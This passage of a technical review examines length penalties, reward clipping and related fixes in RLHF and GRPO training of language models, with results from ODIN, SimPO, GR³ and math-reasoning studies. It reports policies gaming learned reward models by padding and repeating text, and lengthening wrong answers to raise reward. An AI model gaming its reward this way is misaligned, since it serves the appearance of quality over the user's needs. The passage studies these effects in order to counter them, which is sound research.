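| Standard PPO | 94; 50%; 5.50 | 230; 50%; 0.25 | 257; 50%; 0.74 |
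| Length penalty | 72; 44%; 5.20 | reward did not rise | reward did not rise |
| Higher KL coefficient | 97; 43%; 5.20 | 120; 45%; −0.06 | 250; 45%; 0.30 |
| Omitting long outputs | reward did not rise | 127; 48%; −0.13 | reward did not rise |
| Reward scaling | 82; 41%; 5.00 | 128; 49%; −0.05 | 249; 46%; 0.40 |
| SFT model, before PPO | 59; 37%; 4.4 | 100; 42%; −0.45 | 203; 42%; 0.05 |

On RLCD, the length penalty gave the best score relative to answer length. A higher KL coefficient gave the same score, but answers were 25 tokens longer than with the penalty and slightly longer than with standard PPO. Reward scaling gave longer answers and a lower score than the penalty.

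The KL coefficient had a much larger effect on WebGPT, where it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also found that PPO gave shorter answers with a KL penalty. Without one, answers approached the maximum length the model could generate.

On WebGPT, too, PPO could produce much shorter answers with little loss in judged quality. Reward scaling and omission shortened the average answer by more than 100 tokens. The reward model's score fell, but the win rates with the judges, 49% and 48%, were not significantly below 50%.

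Every run that trained successfully still gave longer answers than the SFT model. The study is therefore evidence of lost reward and failed training, not of overly short answers. It does not report answer lengths for the failed runs, so it is unclear whether those answers became too short.

### Testing many penalty strengths

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained many policies with different settings and compared their scores at similar lengths, because testing a single penalty setting cannot show whether a better one exists. They started from Vicuna-7B, an open conversational model, and trained the reward model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

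GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The resulting score is

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties scores 70. Chen and colleagues plotted this score against average length and looked at the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy outscores at the same or a shorter length. Because GPT-4 may favour long answers, they counted a method as better only if it raised the front.

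Their penalty subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens, with $\alpha$ fixed in advance. They chose this over Singhal and colleagues' formula because removing the correlation between reward and length also requires knowing how the two vary together, and that changes during training. A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between reward and length, and $s$ the standard deviation of the lengths. Along the linear trend, each extra token raises the reward by $\rho\sigma/s$, while the penalty in *A Long Way to Go* lowers it by $\sigma/N$. The two cancel only if

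$$s = \rho N$$

With a correlation of 0.72 and $N = 100$, the penalty would cancel the average advantage of longer answers only if lengths had a standard deviation of 72 tokens. If lengths vary more than that, the penalty overcorrects and shorter answers score higher on average, while if they vary less, longer answers keep an advantage. A fixed $\alpha$ does not adjust to the spread of lengths either, but a developer can tune it.

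Chen and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.00005 to 0.001 with PPO, and from 0.000001 to 0.001 with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with that of an answer built from the model's most probable tokens. At the strongest setting, 100 extra tokens reduced the reward by 0.1 points. The penalty raised the Pareto front for both algorithms, so at a given length the penalised policies could score higher than the unpenalised ones. These results are more favourable to penalties than the earlier failures on WebGPT and Stack, though they come from one dataset and from the best runs of a search.

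They also tested reward clipping, which limits the reward model's score to between $-c$ and $c$. An answer that already scores $c$ gains nothing from further padding or further improvement. For PPO, they compared limits of 2 and 4 against no clipping, and a suitable limit improved the win score at lengths close to Vicuna's. With ReMax, a limit of 1 was too tight and hindered learning.

Other settings also affected length. A stronger KL penalty prevented excessive growth but lowered the win score, because the policy stayed closer to Vicuna. Tighter limits on each PPO update raised the front by about 2.5 points. With reward clipping on, however, the KL penalty made little difference at lengths near Vicuna's, and both the tightest and the loosest update limits beat the middle one. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing these settings together.

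Some of their policies averaged fewer tokens than Vicuna's 220. They warn that an average below 210 may indicate lower quality, since Vicuna learned from high-quality demonstrations, and they claim an advantage for their method only at averages of 210 tokens or more. This warning is relevant to over-shortening, but average length alone cannot show whether a particular answer left out something useful.

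### A reward model with a separate score for length

*ODIN* proposes a method of the same name that changes the reward model instead of adding a penalty. A reward model normally has one final layer, called a head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$), which share the rest of the model.

Training the reward model combines three objectives. The sum $r^Q + r^L$ should predict people's choices under the usual Bradley-Terry formula. A second term pushes the length head to follow length and the quality head to ignore it:

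$$\mathcal{L}^{L} = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. The last objective makes the weights of the two heads orthogonal, so that they use different directions in the shared representation. Chen and colleagues also normalise the weights, since a quality head with all-zero weights would otherwise satisfy both added terms. They then discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

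Correlation with length almost disappeared. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of how far two rankings agree, fell from 0.422 for the standard reward model to 0.008, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The accuracy figures are less reassuring when divided by which answer was longer:

| | Standard reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
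| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the longer one more than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, and the accuracies imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of them, compared with about 78% for the standard model. ODIN's scores can still have near-zero correlation with length because Chen and colleagues compute the correlation across answers to many different prompts. Scores can be uncorrelated with length overall and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

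At 210 tokens and above, policies trained with ODIN still had a higher Pareto front than policies trained on the standard reward model, even though the latter were given clipping, a length penalty and a larger search. Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the standard reward model and a length penalty, using 60 prompts at each of three matched lengths, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN each time, by a wider margin at the greater lengths. Because the lengths were similar, a preference for longer or shorter answers cannot easily explain the result.

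In one sample, a PPO policy trained with a length penalty still padded its answer. The prompt asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9, and both this policy and ODIN's correctly refused and gave 8 as the sum. ODIN's policy used 18 tokens, while the PPO policy used 69, repeating the correction and offering further help.

Tests of general ability showed little difference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Vicuna scored 49.81 and ODIN's policies between 49.83 and 49.87. Policies trained on the standard reward model scored between 49.74 and 49.96, so ODIN was not consistently ahead.

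### A penalty that allows longer reasoning

More recent models often write out their reasoning before the answer, and a length penalty can apply differently to each. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3 base models that had no supervised fine-tuning. They trained on about 304,000 mathematics and science problems with checked answers and about 36,000 general prompts from real conversations. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer to the general prompts from −5 to 5, and the length penalty applied only to those prompts.

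The penalty has two parts, each with a maximum deduction of 1:

- The first depends on how much longer the answer is than the reasoning. It is zero up to a difference of 512 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 2,048.
- The second depends on the answer's length alone. It is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then 0.00025 for every token in the answer, and fixed at 1 beyond 4,096 tokens.

Zeng and colleagues double the total before subtracting it, so a 2,000-token answer after 500 tokens of reasoning loses about 2.3 points. If the reasoning grows to 1,500 tokens and the answer stays the same length, the deduction falls to 1 point. The model can therefore earn a higher reward by writing more reasoning.

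One experiment compared Qwen3-8B-Base trained with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, answers to general prompts grew rapidly while the reasoning hardly changed in length. With it, both grew, but the answers stayed shorter than in the unpenalised run. The penalty appears to have moved some of the growth from the answers into the reasoning. Longer reasoning is not necessarily better, however, and the comparison doesn't report benchmark scores.

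The penalty did not prevent excessive length when Zeng and colleagues trained on general prompts alone. Reasoning and answers both became abnormally long after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. The limits on the penalty may have contributed, because it stops growing once an answer passes 4,096 tokens and exceeds its reasoning by more than 2,048.

### Learned rewards that already favour short answers

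A learned reward can favour short answers even without a length penalty. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO on this reward did not lengthen answers, though they do not report that answers got shorter. The outputs eventually began to look strange, and the reward model matched only 68% of held-out preferences, so a reward that favours short answers can have other weaknesses for the policy to exploit.

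They did not combine this reward with a length penalty. With one, a bare refusal could score higher than a safe answer that also explained something.

The training prompts also affect response length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the length of answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, after training with a reward model. Answers averaged 400 tokens when the training prompts were mathematical and 729 when they were conversational, compared with 466 for the base model. Training on mathematical prompts therefore shortened answers to open-ended requests, and adding a length penalty would have shortened them further.

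### Quality lost at shorter lengths

Few studies with learned rewards directly report answers becoming too short, but developers anticipate the problem. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a language model, describes RLHF in which answer length rose quickly under the basic reward. NVIDIA adjusted the reward for each answer's length relative to the others in its group, and gave a further bonus for conciseness only to high-quality answers, so that the model would not learn to write short, poor ones. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

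Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, also report shorter answers at no cost. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length, instead of subtracting a penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B with a learned reward model and tested it on Arena-Hard:

| | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,171 | 77.2 |
| GRPO without length control | 2,343 | 90.6 |
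| GR³ | 1,178 | 92.8 |

Li and colleagues say that subtracting a penalty of any strength rapidly shortens responses and severely reduces performance. Their claim is about subtracted penalties in general, so it is weak evidence about learned rewards. It also conflicts with the improvement that Chen and colleagues found with small values of $\alpha$.

Results were worse when training made responses shorter than the starting model's. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested GR³ and NVIDIA's method on open-ended prompts, using a learned reward model. They compared both with their own method, QGLAS, at settings that cut length by about 30% relative to training without length control. Each score below is an average across three benchmarks, which cover instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing.

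| | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3,792 | 20.46 | 6,571 | 42.95 |
| No length control | 4,207 | 32.04 | 7,199 | 60.30 |
| GR³ | 2,824 | 29.20 | 4,780 | 55.14 |
| NVIDIA's method | 2,877 | 29.14 | 4,935 | 54.80 |
| QGLAS | 2,845 | 32.28 | 4,904 | 60.03 |

With GR³ and NVIDIA's method, responses were about a quarter shorter than the starting model's, and the policies kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement from training without length control. Weng and colleagues also tested QGLAS without its safeguards, so that the length adjustment applied to every answer's reward. This version, the closest in their study to an ordinary penalty, kept only 60% of the improvement on Qwen3-4B. On the difficult requests it scored 16.13, compared with 15.63 for the starting model and 21.03 for training without length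 control.

QGLAS kept practically all of the improvement at the same average length, so the lower token count cannot fully explain the lower quality. Weng and colleagues trace part of the loss to how a length adjustment interacts with the finely graded scores of a learned reward. In an invented example, two answers to a prompt score 0.62 and 0.58, and the better one has 400 tokens while the other has 200. Without a penalty, the better answer is above the group average, so training makes it more probable. A penalty of 0.0005 per token lowers the scores to 0.42 and 0.48, so training now favours the worse answer. If a checker had given 1 and 0 instead, the same penalty would leave 0.8 and −0.1, and the better answer would stay ahead.

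On a fixed set of answers, GR³ reversed the sign of 5.08% of the advantages when it used the learned reward model's scores, but only 0.10% when the same scores were converted to pass or fail. When Qwen3-4B was trained with GR³ again and every reversed advantage was set to zero, the share of the improvement that survived rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, with almost no change in length. Much of the damage came from training on the wrong answers, which a length penalty can cause even if every answer is long enough.

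Two further details make these results poor evidence that the answers became too short to be useful. The token counts include reasoning, so the final answers may have shrunk by much less than a quarter, or not at all. The average scores also stayed above the starting model's. Instruction following fell below the starting model's level, but most of that decline had already occurred in training without length control.

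Reward and readability diverged less in *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions. Its main reward is a pass-or-fail score, unlike the graded reward models above. It adds a length reward that is highest near the length of a reference text and falls for shorter or longer outputs. With the length reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.62 on the paper's benchmark, while a preliminary run without it averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.00. Qwen3-4B averaged 98 tokens and scored 43.52 with the length reward, compared with 130 tokens and 54.41 without it.

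*How2Everything* attributes the higher scores to verbosity, and the shorter instructions did match the references in length, with both averaging 97 tokens. But instructions sometimes need an extra step or warning, and it is unclear from the scores alone whether the 52 tokens missing from Qwen3-8B's instructions were padding or something a reader needed.

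## Repetition and padding under length pressure

The extra tokens in a long answer may repeat an earlier sentence, restate a point in new words, add irrelevant detail, or add detail that makes the answer more complete. A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount per token in all these cases.

A WebGPT sample from Singhal and colleagues contains both repetition and irrelevant detail. The question asks why people see nothing through one closed eye but see black when both are closed. The PPO policy's answer was that the brain combines two images with too little contrast between them, so the result looks dark. The answer then covered depth perception, motion and field of view before repeating the contrast explanation in different words, so a search for repeated sentences would find nothing. The facts about depth perception add new detail but don't help answer the question.

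### Measuring repetition

A program can detect verbatim repetition by looking for n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that occur more than once. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* uses sequences of 40 tokens and deducts 0.05 for each token in the later copy of a repeated sequence. A response that contains the same 60-token paragraph twice therefore loses 3 points. Writing a 30-token sentence twice leads to no deduction, because no 40-token sequence occurs twice, but writing it three times in a row does.

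*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a paper on training mathematical reasoning without correct answers, measures repetition as the length of the longest passage that occurs twice, relative to the length of the response. Researchers also calculate the share of a text's n-grams that are distinct; a lower share means more repetition. None of these measures detects a point restated in new words or shows whether added detail is relevant.

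Human judgment can cover more, but it is less exact. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. One category combined irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause contained one.

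A classifier trained on these labels classified 69.6% of clauses correctly. Wu and colleagues read 20 of its mistakes, and all of them involved background information related to the question. The classifier rarely mistook a direct answer for an error, but it had trouble separating useful detail from padding, and a token count doesn't separate them at all.

### What a length penalty removes first

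With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a 20-token passage must add at least 0.02 to the reward model's score to be worth including. The following values are invented to show how the reward model affects what remains:

| Credit for 20 extra tokens | Repeated sentence | Needed caveat | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model responds to content | 0.00 | 0.05 | Removes the repetition |
| Reward model responds to length | 0.03 | 0.03 | Removes neither |
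| Reward model responds to length and a confident tone | 0.03 | 0.01 | Removes the caveat |

Raising the penalty does not help in the second case, because a penalty large enough to remove the repetition also removes the caveat. The WebGPT reward model was probably close to this case, since almost none of PPO's gain remained when length was held fixed. In the sample from *ODIN*, a policy repeated its correction of 3 + 5 = 9 despite a length penalty, which is also to be expected if the reward model rewards padding.

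What the policy cuts first also depends on how it learns to shorten its answers. It can shorten almost any answer by making the end-of-text marker more probable. Removing a repeated sentence from the middle is a more specific change, because the policy must learn to skip that sentence and continue with the next point.

Stopping early removes whatever comes last. If a response is stuck in a loop, this removes repetition, as the length penalty's designer intended. But if an answer ends with exceptions or warnings, it removes those and leaves any repetition in the opening paragraphs. The penalty also gives little guidance about where to cut, since it applies to the whole response. Under GRPO, for example, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens worth keeping.

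### Training on length alone

A targeted search found no study that measures repetition with and without a length penalty. Zeng and colleagues trained a model both ways and reported the lengths of the reasoning and answers, but not how much of the text was repeated. The closest evidence from RLHF comes from experiments that changed other parts of the training.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

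$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. Repeating a sentence would therefore earn as much reward as adding an explanation of the same length.

They trained policies on this reward with and without the KL penalty. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model.

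| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only reward, with KL penalty | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
| Length-only reward, without KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |

Training on the length-only reward with the KL penalty did about as well as ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and RLCD, the resulting answers were shorter than the longest SFT answers but had higher win rates. A preference for length among the simulated judges cannot explain that difference, so training must have changed something besides the answers' length.

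Without the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer, and their win rates were no longer significantly above 50%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive text is probably further from what the SFT model would write, so it receives a larger KL penalty. The policy may then have to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

They did not test this hypothesis by counting repetition. On Stack, removing the KL penalty made almost no difference. They also generated the evaluation answers with a repetition penalty of 1.2, a decoding setting that makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen. This could have hidden verbatim loops that the policy had learned.

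Repetition may not always incur a large KL penalty. Language models, including SFT models, often give a high probability to repeating a sentence that has already occurred several times, so a loop may add a large penalty when it starts but little as it continues.

The RLCD policy trained without the KL penalty also overshot its target length. The formula gives a 163-token answer a reward of only 0.64, compared with 0.82 for a 98-token answer. Ordinary PPO training on this dataset capped generation at 156 tokens, but evaluation allowed up to 256. If the length-only runs used the same limits, some of the excess length may have occurred because the policy had not learned to stop, whether or not it was repeating itself.

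Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, made a similar comparison on the summarization dataset TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, summaries averaged 51 tokens and had a win rate of 58%. With no KL penalty, they averaged 220 tokens and had a win rate of 42%. The paper does not specify what the summaries were judged against, but the win rates add up to 100%, so GPT-4 may have compared the two policies with each other.

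This result is also consistent with the KL penalty preventing padding, but Shen and colleagues did not measure repetition. A 220-token summary can lose because it is too long, even if every sentence is new. Shen and colleagues also describe a chat policy that collapsed into talking to itself after over-optimizing the reward model, which adds length without necessarily repeating any phrase.

### Repetition from the training formula

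Length pressure can lead to repetition without a separate reward model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, but score each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\beta$ only sets the scale of the score. Dividing by $|y|$ is the same length normalization that beam search uses, and without this division the score is a sum.

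Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, and each token has a log-probability of −1. The sums are −200 and −100, so the preferred answer starts 100 behind. If the shorter answer's score stays the same, training must raise the preferred answer's average log-probability above −0.5 to put it ahead. If the scores are averages instead, both answers start at −1, and a small change is enough. Meng and colleagues argue that using the sum inflates the probability of long sequences and increases the risk of degenerate text.

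Removing the normalization produced long, repetitive outputs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a policy built on the Mistral-7B base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for one built on the instruction-tuned version. This win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, so the drops probably reflect lower quality and not just a difference in length.

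The correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without length normalization and 0.34 with it. DPO's correlation was in between, at 0.59, but its answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so the correlation does not directly measure how long a model's own answers will be. The evidence for repetition comes from reading the outputs rather than from counting repetitions.

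Length normalization also differs from a length penalty because it doesn't lower an answer's score just for being longer. Two answers with the same average log-probability get the same score, whatever their lengths. The experiment shows that removing a bias toward length can reduce repetition, but it doesn't show what happens when developers subtract a penalty from a learned reward.

### Separate rewards for repetition and completeness

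Wu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by giving the policy three learned rewards instead of a single score for the whole answer. The first gives +1 to each clause that appears free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and −1 to every other clause. The second scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. A relevant clause can therefore raise the total reward even though it lengthens the answer.

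They trained T5-large, a small language model, with PPO and varied the weight on the clause reward:

| Weight on the clause reward | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 109.6 | 98.7 | 74.9 |
| Clauses scored as free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence | 42.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% |
| Sentences scored as factually correct | 86.0% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Completeness score | 0.241 | 0.139 | −0.231 |

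Giving the clause reward a higher weight made answers shorter and more relevant, but also less complete and less accurate. This happened even though the clause reward targeted particular kinds of bad text and the completeness reward remained in place. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clause reward discouraged the policy from using the supplied passages, which contained both supporting and irrelevant information. The classifier's difficulty with background information may also have contributed to the drop in completeness and accuracy.

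Removing the clause reward raised average length on the development set from 102 to 179 tokens, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, since copying almost everything leaves little out. Removing the completeness reward instead lowered the score to 0.12. These answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information. Their average length fell only to 94 tokens, a change that would not look alarming on a graph.

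The scores in these comparisons come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so they could overstate the gains, but human evaluation offers some independent support. Ordinary RLHF, with a single preference-based reward, produced more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence than the SFT model, and the policy with separate rewards produced less than ordinary RLHF. Judges also found the separate-reward policy's answers more complete than ordinary RLHF's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. The error category combines three problems, so the results do not show how much of the change was in repetition.

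### Repetition when a program checks the answer

When answers are checked for correctness, the clearest case of repetition comes from a reward that sometimes favoured longer responses. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned between +2 and +1, decreasing with length. A wrong answer earned −10 at zero length, increasing toward 0 as the response approached the length limit. Any response that reached the limit earned −10.

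The aim was to encourage more reasoning on problems the model had not solved. But a wrong response received a reward of about −8.5 at a quarter of the maximum length, −5 at half, and about −1.5 at three quarters. If the model could not solve a problem, any extra text improved the reward as long as the response stopped before the limit.

With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often; the researchers counted uses of that word as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach. When training accuracy was low, the reward favored length more strongly, and curbing the repetition required a stronger penalty.

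The researchers then added the 40-token repetition penalty, which shortened the reasoning and improved results on the test benchmarks. Penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than subtracting the penalty once from the whole response, presumably because this showed the model where the repetition occurred.

They also discounted the repetition penalty, so that it mostly affected tokens shortly before the repeated text. With a discount factor of 0.999, a token 100 places earlier receives about 90% of the penalty, compared with 37% at 0.99. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 55.7% with no discounting, 58.0% at 0.999 and 57.8% at 0.99. Results were less consistent on the other three benchmarks, where 0.99 was worse than no discounting, so concentrating the penalty too close to the repetition can reduce accuracy.

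A reward that includes length does not always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* compared a reward for format and length with a reward for correct answers. Both runs started with high repetition, mainly because the model wrote its final-answer marker several times. Repetition then fell sharply within 15 training steps and stayed low in both runs. The repetition analysis covers only these two rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length term.

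A repetition penalty could also discourage useful text, especially if it applied to very short sequences. A three-token sequence can recur whenever a solution repeats an expression from one line to the next, so the penalty would reduce the reward for necessary steps as well as loops.

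## How penalties produce short wrong answers when correctness is checked

When a learned reward model scores shortened responses lower, it is hard to tell whether they got worse, because the missing words may have been padding. Results on math problems with known answers are easier to interpret, because researchers can count the correct answers before and after training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small reasoning model with a length penalty and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The model solved 444 problems before training and 340 afterwards, while its average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561.

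Checking only the final answer doesn't detect explanations that have become too brief to follow. A drop in correct answers also doesn't prove that the problems needed more tokens, since training can damage a model's reasoning in other ways. But a judge's preference for long text, which complicates the results with learned rewards, cannot explain the loss of 104 correct answers.

### How GRPO magnifies a small penalty

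In its usual version, GRPO turns the rewards of a group of $G$ answers into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose every answer in the group is wrong, and a length penalty gives an answer of $\ell_i$ tokens the reward $-\beta\ell_i$. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the length penalty, following Lee and colleagues, and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient in earlier formulas. If the lengths have mean $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, the rewards have mean $-\beta\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $\beta\sigma_\ell$, so

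$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\ell_i + \beta\bar\ell}{\beta\sigma_\ell} = \frac{\bar\ell - \ell_i}{\sigma_\ell}$$

The weight $\beta$ cancels out of the advantages, so four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether $\beta$ is 0.3 or 0.0003. The scale of the lengths cancels too, so wrong answers of 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens would get the same four advantages.

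Without a length penalty, all four wrong answers would have a reward and an advantage of 0, so the group would not change the policy. With even a tiny penalty, the same group produces a full-strength update toward shorter wrong answers, and it contains no correct answer to offset this.

The cancellation is only approximate, because implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001, the advantages shrink by about 9%.

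Groups in which every answer is wrong come mostly from hard problems. If the model makes 16 independent attempts at a problem it solves 70% of the time, it almost never gets them all wrong. The probability of 16 wrong answers is 2.8% when the success rate is 20%, 44% when it is 5%, and 85% when it is 1%. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on problems where the model may need more reasoning.

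In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty's weight matters because the difference between correct and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. At a 70% success rate, the standard deviation is about 0.46, and a correct answer's advantage is about 2.2 higher than a wrong one's. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.01 from a wrong answer's reward at the maximum length, and proportionally less at shorter lengths. Lengthening a wrong answer by half the maximum then lowers its advantage by only 0.011.

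The cancellation also applies when all answers in a group are correct and their rewards differ only in the brevity bonus. A problem with a 95% success rate produces such a group 44% of the time. Exempting wrong answers from the penalty therefore removes the effect on the hardest problems but not on the easiest.

### Penalties on correct and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues compared 11 reward designs on Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt and a reasoning limit of $L = 8{,}192$ tokens, for 1,200 steps. The plain penalty was

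$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at the limit earns 0.7 and an empty wrong answer earns 0, so this reward always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. At step 400, the policy still scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with 3,279 tokens. By step 1,200, it had fallen to 68.0% with 561 tokens.

Another set of runs gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and varied $\beta$, the weight on the length of wrong answers. Lee and colleagues ran $\beta = 0$ twice with different random seeds. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens:

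| Step | $\beta=0$, run A | $\beta=0$, run B | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.05$ | $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%; 4,678 | 87.8%; 2,778 | 87.8%; 2,879 | 88.0%; 3,366 | 86.8%; 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%; 3,937 | 80.6%; 1,634 | 76.0%; 1,598 | 83.8%; 1,823 | 87.6%; 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%; 2,977 | 67.8%; 970 | 65.4%; 1,005 | 62.8%; 832 | 82.8%; 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%; 2,571 | 55.8%; 984 | 62.4%; 881 | 56.0%; 594 | 67.8%; 1,392 |
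| 1,200 | 84.4%; 2,255 | 59.6%; 591 | 65.8%; 901 | 61.8%; 991 | 66.2%; 1,453 |

All three runs with a weight on wrong answers collapsed, including the one whose weight, 0.01, was 30 times smaller than the bonus for correct answers. Of the two runs with no such weight, one remained stable and the other ended at 59.6%.

Run A may not have been as stable as its final score suggests. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when reasoning averages fewer than 500 tokens and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Run A had dropped 4.2 points from its peak, and its responses were still getting shorter when training stopped. On harder benchmarks, it had already lost much more:

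| | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%; 5,553 | 76.4%; 7,958 | 30.0%; 13,298 | 55.3%; 9,579 |
| Reward for correctness only | 88.8%; 4,091 | 77.6%; 6,277 | 33.3%; 11,836 | 56.2%; 7,982 |
| Plain penalty | 68.0%; 561 | 40.2%; 965 | 0.0%; 1,810 | 32.5%; 1,222 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, run A | 84.4%; 2,255 | 70.9%; 4,149 | 10.0%; 8,191 | 33.2%; 4,767 |
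| Adaptive bonus | 88.4%; 2,134 | 78.1%; 3,509 | 36.7%; 8,922 | 55.3%; 5,177 |

Run A lost 4.4 points on MATH-500 but 22.1 on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, so a developer who tested only on MATH-500 would have missed the larger loss. The plain penalty also lowered scores more on harder problems, by 36.2 points on MATH-Hard compared with 20.8 on MATH-500. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a fixed penalty per token was worse for hard questions than for easy ones.

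Training on correctness alone shortened responses on MATH-500 by 26% with no loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that training limited the length of reasoning, and a response that reached the limit without a final answer earned no correctness reward. Some of the original length was evidently unnecessary, so shortening alone is not evidence of harm.

### Whether the penalty on wrong answers caused the collapse

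Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to penalising the length of wrong answers. They argue that groups with both right and wrong answers push the model weakly but steadily toward shorter answers, while groups with only wrong answers occasionally cause very large updates. Their Proposition 1 states that the advantages in an all-wrong group grow without limit as its answers become similar in length.

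The claimed divergence does not follow from the formula. With two wrong answers, the standard deviation of the lengths and each answer's distance from the mean are both half the gap between the lengths. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, or both zero if the lengths are identical. In the proposition's own calculation, the value 1 appears before the claim of divergence. Divergence would require the standard deviation to shrink while the gap stays fixed, which is impossible with two answers.

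Advantages in larger groups are also bounded. With the population standard deviation, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for 16 answers. The cancellation of $\beta$ is the only part of the argument that still holds. The updates stay bounded, but they do not shrink as the answers converge on the same length.

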